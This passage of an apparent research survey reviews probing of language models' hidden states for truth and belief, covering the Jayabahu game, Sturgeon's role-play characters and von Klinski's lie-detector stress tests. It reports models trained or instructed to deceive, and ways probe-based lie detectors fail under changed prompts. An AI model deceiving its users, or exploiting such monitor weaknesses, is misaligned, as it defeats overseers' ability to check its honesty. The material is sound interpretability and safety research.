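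Park and colleagues suggest that on TruthfulQA and BBQ, the models' habit of giving a definite answer overrides what they have encoded. BBQ questions describe a situation and ask, for instance, which of two people behaved badly. In about half of them, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%.

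The labelled-training objection applies strongly here. A probe trained on BBQ learns that "undetermined" is often right, and could gain many points from that alone. The gap between probes and outputs is large on tests where it helps to know what counts as a good answer, and close to zero on the MMLU science questions and ARC-Challenge, which mainly require subject knowledge. Park and colleagues partly answered the objection by finding that the directions behind the probes carried over to some extent to other tasks that need similar skills, which should not happen if a probe had learned only one test's conventions.

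In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is among the options, which removes one of the main ways a model can fail to express what it knows. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the model had to come up with the answer itself, and the probe sometimes ranked first an answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. This difference may explain why the gaps on knowledge tests are small.

Villuri and colleagues offer a way to diagnose a disagreement between a probe and a model's answers, for example when the answers are no better than guessing. They compare both with the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO". Measuring this gap requires access to the token scores but no training.

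| Probe's AUC | AUC of the score gap | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model ranks the claims correctly, but the threshold is in the wrong place | Shift the threshold or add examples |
| High | About 0.5 | The hidden states contain the verdict, but the output misses it | Only access to hidden states helps |
| Low | Low | A linear probe finds no verdict | None |

Only the middle row supports the claim that a model holds a verdict it does not express. Across 90 model-prompt combinations from three model families, the distance of the scores from the threshold accounted for most of the variation in accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). So most disagreements in this test were the kind in the top row.

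To check that the diagnosis could also come out negative, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was false. On long paths, the score gap had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no verdict to find. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the score gap 0.59. Even with threshold errors excluded, the probe picked up a modest amount of information missing from the output.

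Reading errors can also add to the disagreement. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 84.8% right in its written answers, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". When the researchers used the score gap with a fitted threshold instead, the larger model got 94.2%.

### Models in character

Role-play offers a cleaner test because the researcher knows in advance that the model's statements should differ from its information about the world. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B speak as 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on the same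 topics that the character would have rejected.

The probe in this study learned from 1,600 general true and false statements unrelated to the characters, so it could not have learned which period claims were right. This partly answers the objection about labelled training. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1.

The researchers had trained the probe on plain text but applied it to text in a chat template, which could change the hidden states so much that the probe no longer separated true from false. To check this, they put new true and false statements in the template and measured how well the plain-text probe told them apart. Its AUC was 0.92 for Llama at layer 56 and 0.99 for Qwen at layer 24, close to the roughly 0.98 of a probe trained and tested in the same format. At Llama's layers 24 to 30 it fell to chance,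 so readings from those layers would have been meaningless. The template also shifted all the scores up or down together, so the researchers compare scores instead of reading them as absolute degrees of belief.

They changed the models in several ways. One was to fine-tune them on 300 in-character questions and answers per person. Another, Open Character Training, instils a written description of the character's outlook through several stages of training. For comparison, they used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. Each model then had to deal with a false claim that the researchers had placed in its own earlier reply. In one test they replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and in another they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for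 Llama were:

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the false claims | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character questions and answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the simplest training, the model took on the character's identity in 98.4% of replies, but the probe's scores hardly moved and the model usually gave up the character's claims when challenged. When the claims were true today and the character would also have accepted them, the model defended them 64.9% of the time, so it was not just giving way to any pressure. The probe's scores and the answers to follow-up questions agree with each other and disagree with the first reply. This is good evidence that a model can state something it does not otherwise treat as true.

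This is weaker evidence of a confident contradiction in Liu and colleagues' sense. After the training on questions and answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and were also accepted in the characters' time. An ordinary falsehood scores far below 0.43, but the training added only about 0.05, so most of the score must predate it, perhaps because old scientific errors sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

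The probe also only loosely predicted whether the model would defend a particular claim. Among the characters' claims, the model defended about 7% of those with a probe score one standard deviation below the mean and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it, so a tester could not use the probe alone to tell which claims the model would defend.

### Truth or the expected answer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements that a model answers truthfully. The labels "this is true" and "the model will answer that this is true" are then the same for every training example, so the examples can't determine which one the probe has learned. The difference appears only when the model answers untruthfully, which is when a tester most needs the probe.

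*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show this. The system message states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it as an ally or a rival. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It replies with a letter, and the prompt changes which letters stand for 0 and 1 on every trial.

Reward training taught Gemma 2 9B to answer every rival in the test falsely. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer when applied to conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The true bit was still in the hidden states, since a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same states.

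The arithmetic explains the first figure. With a rival, the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so any fixed set of scores satisfies

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the answer that the game calls for, so it detects that answer almost perfectly but was mislabeled as a truth probe.

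Training on both kinds of conversation worked partly because it gave the probe about twice as many examples, including labelled cases of deception, which a tester who doesn't yet know whether a model deceives won't have. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have detected a stored copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely, but the models in that version did not deceive reliably. The reversal also did not occur in every model. Two models that gave rivals the same bit regardless of the truth kept AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 with the probe trained on allies.

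A probe can pick up a signal of the answer a model is about to give. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would write "True" or "False" before either had written anything, whether the instructions asked for truth, deception or neither. A probe that has picked up this signal will agree with the output because both measure the same thing, so its low mismatch rate is not independent confirmation.

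A model's opinion of its own answer is another signal that usually matches the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers from each of four instruction-tuned models to questions about mathematics and film actors. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The informative cases were those in which the model, with at least 70% confidence, rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

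Lu then built a simple labelled probe by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers, and tested it on the other subject. When correctness and the model's own judgement differed, the probe tended to follow the judgement. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the question about belief, so the question could not have caused this.

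Lu selected those cases because the model's judgement was wrong in them, so a probe that accurately read the model's evidence would be wrong in them too. This counts in the probe's favour if the aim is to measure what the model believes rather than what is true. But it weakens the idea that probes reveal a hidden grasp of the truth that the model won't express. It also suggests that some disagreements between a probe and a written reply are the same as those between the answer a model writes and its judgement of that answer, and that a follow-up question would expose them without a probe.

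The study covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and uses only linear differences between averages, so a probe fitted in a different way might separate the two signals.

### Decodable and used

A probe may correctly read information that has no effect on what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, about 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper describes the value as present but not used. The probe can't show whether the model believed, in the ordinary sense, either that value or the answer it gave.

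Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and observing the output. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021, which removes the information a probe reads and checks whether the model's performance suffers. They found that a probe's accuracy need not predict how much the removal matters. Other researchers have pushed hidden states along a truth direction. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), this nudges models towards truthful text, although their predictions sometimes still don't match the direction.

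Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to respond deceptively to factual statements and used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of thousands. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

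Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed the model's answer on 13.0% of statements, and removing 54 changed 26.9%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of this ordering is expected, because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that the answer depended little on features the probe weighted heavily. In repeated runs the difference was smaller, at 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for the probe's own. On 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which suggests that it weakened support for the word "True" rather than making the model honest.

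Jayabahu found a similar split. Adding the successful probe's direction to the deceptive Gemma model's hidden states made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals truthful. In a version of the model that was instructed to deceive instead of being trained with rewards, the direction learned from allies predicted the truth poorly but changed the answers more than the accurate direction did.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test so far, comparing two versions of Gemma 2 9B trained on the same task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer the user's hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. Bayes' rule gives the ideal degree of belief about each preference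 after each round. One version was trained to imitate the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the other was trained on the user's actual choices.

Probes could recover beliefs about the preferences from both fine-tuned models, more accurately from the Bayes-trained one, but almost nothing from the original model. This is good evidence against the objection that the probes merely learned the task from their labels, because such probes should have succeeded on the original model too.

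The researchers then replaced part of each hidden state with the average state of cases in which the user, for example, strongly preferred low prices. If the model acts on this information, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal program's would.

| Test | Bayes-trained model | Model trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal program | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 (near chance) |
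| Correct response to a belief taken from the other model | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement when a formula acts on the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Inserting a random vector of the same size hardly changed any answers, so the effect in the Bayes-trained model came from the content of the belief. In its upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but inserting a different one no longer changed the recommendation. The model therefore used the belief in lower layers but not in upper ones, and a probe's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens at once, since changing a single position had no effect. A failed intervention at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the information.

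The last row of the table comes closest to measuring whether a model has better information than its answers show. Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the formula that the ideal program uses to choose a flight. The formula's choices were only 0.02 better than the Bayes-trained model's own recommendations, so that model was already using nearly all of what it had encoded. For the other model the formula's choices were 0.09 better, so its hidden states supported better recommendations than it gave.

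## How stable probe readings are when the wording or prompt changes

A probe reads a hidden state that the model computes from the tokens in the prompt, so changing a word, adding an instruction or using a different system message changes the probe's input and may change its output. Researchers who use probes often hope to avoid the prompt sensitivity of the other readouts, because a probe that scores a plain statement needs no list of options, answer letters or reply format.

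A probe's reading can change with the wording or prompt for two reasons. The model may represent the claim differently, in which case an accurate reading should change too. Or the model may still separate true claims from false ones, but along a different direction in its hidden states, so the old probe's weights no longer fit. Training a new probe on the changed prompts helps tell these cases apart. If the new probe works where the old one fails, the hidden states still contain the information.

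### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes stay accurate when statements are negated with "not". They rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year, a small neural network that reads the hidden state near the end of a statement. They used Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, now long outdated. They trained the probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a subject left out of training and on negated statements about that subject. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

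| Test statements | Trained on affirmative statements | Negated statements on another subject added to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored below 50% on the negated facts, which shows that they had learned something whose relation to truth partly reverses when "not" is added. A probe that is right on 82% of affirmative statements and ignores "not" would be right on about 18% of their negations. The actual scores were between 18% and 50%. The probes in the last column did little better than chance, even though they had also seen the affirmative versions of the test statements in training.

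Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that matches truth only in the training data. They also doubt that more data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and nearly all such statements are commonly believed and easy to verify. A probe that has learned "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the same tests as one that has learned "true".

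Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure came more from the model than from the probe. They trained three kinds of linear probe and a neural network on affirmative statements about six subjects, then tested them on the negated versions. They counted a subject as a success if the test AUC was above 0.5.

| Model | Subjects on which the probes succeeded |
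|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the four kinds of probe performed almost identically, which supports the reply. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size but have different results. But the success criterion is lenient, since a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would pass even though it ranks 45% of pairs in the wrong order.

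How well a probe handles rewording can also depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false statements of this kind almost perfectly. But at layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

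To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in the hidden states. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the reversing direction gives the opposite reading when they do. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

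Differences between models may not fully explain why some probes carry over to negated statements and others don't. Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, and for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B they chose layers 12 and 13, where the reversing direction may still have been strong. A later layer might have given a better result. Poulis and colleagues found that probes carried over well from affirmative to negated statements in all four of their models, including a Gemma 2 model with only 2 billion parameters, though they tested this only on statements about cities. The layer probably doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read three of the last eight or so layers of a 60-layer model. The age of that model seems a better explanation.

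Probes can also fail on statements that combine several facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues' probes also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on statements listing two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on statements listing five, while a probe trained on five cities reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information that the first probe did not detect.

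### Measuring contradictions without labels

A tester who doesn't know which statements are true can still check a probe by pairing each statement with its negation and measuring the share of pairs that get opposite labels. Suppose a probe scores 100 pairs and labels exactly one statement true in 88 of them, both true in 9 and both false in 3. Its labels are consistent on 88% of pairs. Counting the two kinds of contradiction separately is useful, because a probe that labels both statements true probably has too low a threshold or doesn't respond to "not".

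A probe can score almost perfectly on this measure without detecting whether statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with contrast-consistent search, whose loss rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for the affirmative statements and 0.035 for the negated ones. The probe therefore classified the two statements in nearly every pair oppositely, but its accuracy was only 55% because it had learned to detect which statement contained "not". The researchers had subtracted each group's average hidden state, as the method prescribes, but the probe behind these figures was a neural network, which can pick up other differences between the groups.

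The check is more informative if the tester varies which statement in each pair is true and includes some pairs with known answers. A probe that detects "not" gets every true affirmative statement right and every true negated statement wrong, so reporting accuracy separately for these two kinds exposes it.

### Rewording the question

The most direct test of stability is to reword a claim and check whether the probe's reading changes, but there is little evidence from such tests. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues reported whether a probe's reading for a single question stays the same when the question is reworded.

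*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that an unusual kind of probe failed under paraphrase. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, then used a linear probe to tell the hidden states of the two versions apart. In four of the five models, the probe's AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers, and in the smallest it reached 0.9997. On paraphrased versions of the same questions, the AUC fell to near chance.

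These models had been fine-tuned on false answers, so we can learn little from the result about how a truth probe behaves on an ordinary model. The probe had to detect the effects of one kind of training rather than whether a claim was true, and such training leaves traces of its own. Zolfaghari used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and could detect LoRA training from the first layer with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 whatever the content of the training data. This trace was largely, though not entirely, distinct from the one related to right and wrong answers.

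Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depends on the surface wording of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. In four of the five models, the probe's AUC changed by less than 0.007 when Zolfaghari moved it from TruthfulQA to MMLU exam questions, which are worded very differently. A probe that depended on the original wording should have failed there too.

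A more useful experiment would train a truth probe on an unmodified model, reword each test question several times, and count how often the probe's classification of the same claim changes. That would give a flip rate that could be compared with those for written answers and option letters.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most truth probes are trained on bare statements, but a tester may want to read a probe after asking the model to do something with the statement, such as judge whether it is correct. To compare the two cases, Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:".

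They compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors). For statements about city locations, the two probes' vectors became almost orthogonal. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0. The two probes were therefore hardly more alike than two random directions. For arithmetic and counting, the similarity was higher in the last layers.

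Low similarity between two probes' weights doesn't prove that their readings differ. Suppose a hidden state consisted of two numbers, both 1 for a true statement and both −1 for a false one. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second have orthogonal weights, yet they agree on every statement. They would disagree only if a change of prompt altered one number but not the other. Researchers therefore also need to apply a probe trained on one prompt to hidden states from the other prompt.

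Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements, then tested them on prompts that included an instruction. With the instruction, performance dropped sharply at certain layers on plain and negated city statements and was consistently much worse on counting statements. It fell less drastically on arithmetic. New probes trained with the instruction generally worked, although for some tasks they could separate true from false only at later layers or less clearly. Where a new probe worked and the old one failed, the model's activations still separated true from false, but along a different direction.

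Several differently worded instructions produced probes that were highly similar to each other. One instruction asked whether the statement was true or false, and another asked whether the model was able to evaluate its truthfulness. The similarity suggests that a tester could train a probe on one instruction and read it under another, but all of these prompts ended in "Answer:", and the control experiments suggest that the ending matters a great deal.

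| Prompt around the statement | Probe's direction compared with that for the bare statement |
|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" before, "Answer:" after | Nearly orthogonal for simple facts |
| The same, but ending in a full stop instead of a colon | Same result |
| "Is the following correct?" before, nothing after | Highly similar |
| "Read the following sentence." before, "Answer:" after | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with an instruction to judge |
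| A meaningless sentence before, "Answer:" after | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with an instruction to judge |

The question alone hardly changed the probe's direction. Ending the prompt in "Answer:" changed it even when the prompt did not ask for a judgement, and combining the two changed it most. A plausible explanation is that the model prepares its reply at "Answer:", so the probe reads a state that may already partly encode a "Yes" or "No". With a bare statement, the probe reads only what the model computes while processing the text. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' replies, so this is a guess. If it is right, probes trained on such prompts are less independent of the model's output than probes trained on bare statements.

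At layer 25, the instruction also helped a probe trained on two-step sums carry over to city statements. The probe did poorly without an instruction but had an average AUC of 0.96 with one. The control prompts did not produce this gain, so the request for a judgement mattered here. The instruction did not help the probes carry over to the harder counting statements.

The study covers models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the details vary by model. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly when probes moved from counting to simple facts.

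### A sentence before the statement

A probe's reading of a statement can reasonably change when the premise before it supports or contradicts it. Schouten and colleagues therefore needed measures that separate reasonable responses from inconsistent ones in their tests with premises.

They start from the premise effect, which is the change in the probe's score for a hypothesis $H$ when a premise $Q$ comes before it:

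$$PE = p(H; Q) - p(H)$$

The effect, $PE$, should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. The researchers then replace the premise with something else and express any unwarranted change as a multiple of $PE$. In an invented example, the hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.90 after the premise, so $PE$ is 0.40.

| What comes before the hypothesis | Probe's score | What the score should be | Error |
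|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| An unrelated premise | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |
| The premise, described as incorrect, if the model accepts the description | 0.65 | 0.50 or less | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |
| The premise, described as incorrect, if the model relies on its own view of the premise | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |

The last two rows use the same score but make different assumptions about the model. One assumes that the model accepts the prompt's description of the premise, so it should stop treating the premise as support once the premise is described as incorrect. The other assumes that the model relies on its own view of the premise and should ignore the description. No probe can satisfy both assumptions, and the two errors add up to at least 1. Under either assumption, it is a fault if a hypothesis becomes more probable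 when its supporting premise is described as incorrect than when the same premise is described as correct.

The first two rows are easier to judge, because nonsense or an irrelevant sentence gives no reason to change a belief. The next table shows the average errors for Llama 2 7B on school science questions. The option probabilities are the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect". The probes are linear probes trained on labelled data and read at the layer where they are most accurate.

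| Readout | Accuracy | Error with random characters | Error with an unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

An error of about 1 means that random characters moved the reading as far as the real premise did. By this measure, the probe trained without premises was no more stable than the model's own option probabilities, although it was much more accurate. Training with premises roughly halved the errors. The probe's sensitivity to irrelevant text therefore depended on its training examples, and reading hidden states alone did not remove it.

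The errors are expressed as multiples of the premise effect, so equal errors can correspond to changes of different sizes. A supporting premise raised the average option probability from 0.50 to 0.61 and the score of the probe trained without premises from 0.50 to 0.78. An error of 1 is therefore a larger change in the probe's score than in the option probability.

Schouten and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the later layers of the tuned version, the readings depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If so, a user's false remark early in a conversation could change a probe's reading of a later claim. That would be an error if the tester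 wanted to know what the model believes without the conversation, but not if the tester wanted to know what it would conclude from the conversation.

Bao and colleagues found that probes were more stable with another kind of context. They trained probes on plain statements and applied them to answers to MMLU questions, with five worked examples at the start of the prompt. Results were nearly the same whether all five examples were right or three were wrong, so the probe's output seemed to depend on whether the final answer was right, not on whether the examples were.

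That comparison used AUC and two measures of calibration, averaged over many questions, so changes in individual verdicts could cancel out and go undetected. AUC alone would also not detect a shift that raised every score by the same amount.

Such shifts matter when a probe is used to give yes-or-no verdicts. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and kept the answers that a probe trained on plain statements scored above 0.5. Of every 100 answers, about 55 were right and 45 wrong, and this filter kept 51 of the right ones and 29 of the wrong ones. The probe trained on statements still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the 0.5 threshold was too low.

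### Chat templates and system messages

A probe trained on plain text can fail on a conversation. The role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this and found that the result depended on the layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Two linear probes were trained on the same true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. The first was trained on the bare statements and read the last token of each. The second was trained on conversations in which the user asks for a fact and the model replies with the statement. It read the end-of-turn token, which closes the reply. This token is the same in every conversation, so differences in its hidden state can't come from the token itself.

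To test the probes, the researchers had the model answer about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who believes something false, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The AUC for telling true answers from false ones was 0.628 for the probe trained on bare statements and 0.899 for the probe trained on conversations.

Changing the format produced a large gain, but the comparison changed the template and the token together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The layers also differed slightly, with layer 18 used for the bare statements and layer 20 for the conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues' plain-text probe also failed at relatively early layers of this model, so the choice of layer may explain part of the poor score. A tester who trains a probe on plain text and uses it in a conversation should first check it on known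 facts in the conversation format.

In the first version of the test, every true answer followed a system message describing a helpful assistant, and every false one followed a message describing a character. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the character and ignoring the answer. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's system message. The answers and their labels stayed the same, so comparing the two versions directly tests whether changing the prompt alters the probe's ranking.

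The table also includes a test in which the system message requires, for example, a number in square brackets, while the right answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All figures are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own system message | Both answers after the character's message | Right answer breaks a format rule |
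|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in conversations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system message | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
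| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When the true answers got a new system message, the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so the probe usually ranked the false answer as more honest than the true one. The scores of the probes trained on statements in conversations and on answers that repeat or contradict the system message hardly changed.

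A probe whose score drops in the middle column may still be reading the model correctly. If the model represents the Earth as flat while playing a flat-earther, a probe that follows the character reads that representation correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as an error because they define a lie relative to the assistant's default belief, which is the answer the model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can harm a user regardless of why the model gives it.

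The format test doesn't depend on that choice. A rule about brackets is no evidence about the sum of 7 and 6, so it shouldn't change any reasonable belief about the answer. Yet the first six probes all did worse than chance, and most of them ranked the wrong answer above the right one in over 80% of pairs. They had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

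The probe in the last row comes from von Klinski and colleagues. They added training questions whose system message orders the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled the replies by whether they were correct, not by whether they obeyed. Honesty and obedience therefore no longer went together in the training data, so the researchers say a perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. The high scores on the characters' answers are better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. The probe also kept an AUC of at least 0.9 on the characters' answers in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

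A probe can pass a list of known tests and still be unstable. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the format test and on two similar tests, one in which the prompt made a false answer more likely and one in which it described a character who privately held a false belief. But when both answers followed the character's system message, its AUC was 0.171. Something else in those prompts affected its reading, and the researchers have not identified it. They also tested the characters only in single questions and answers, and they cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues which found that a model's internal representations of truth can change greatly over a longer conversation.
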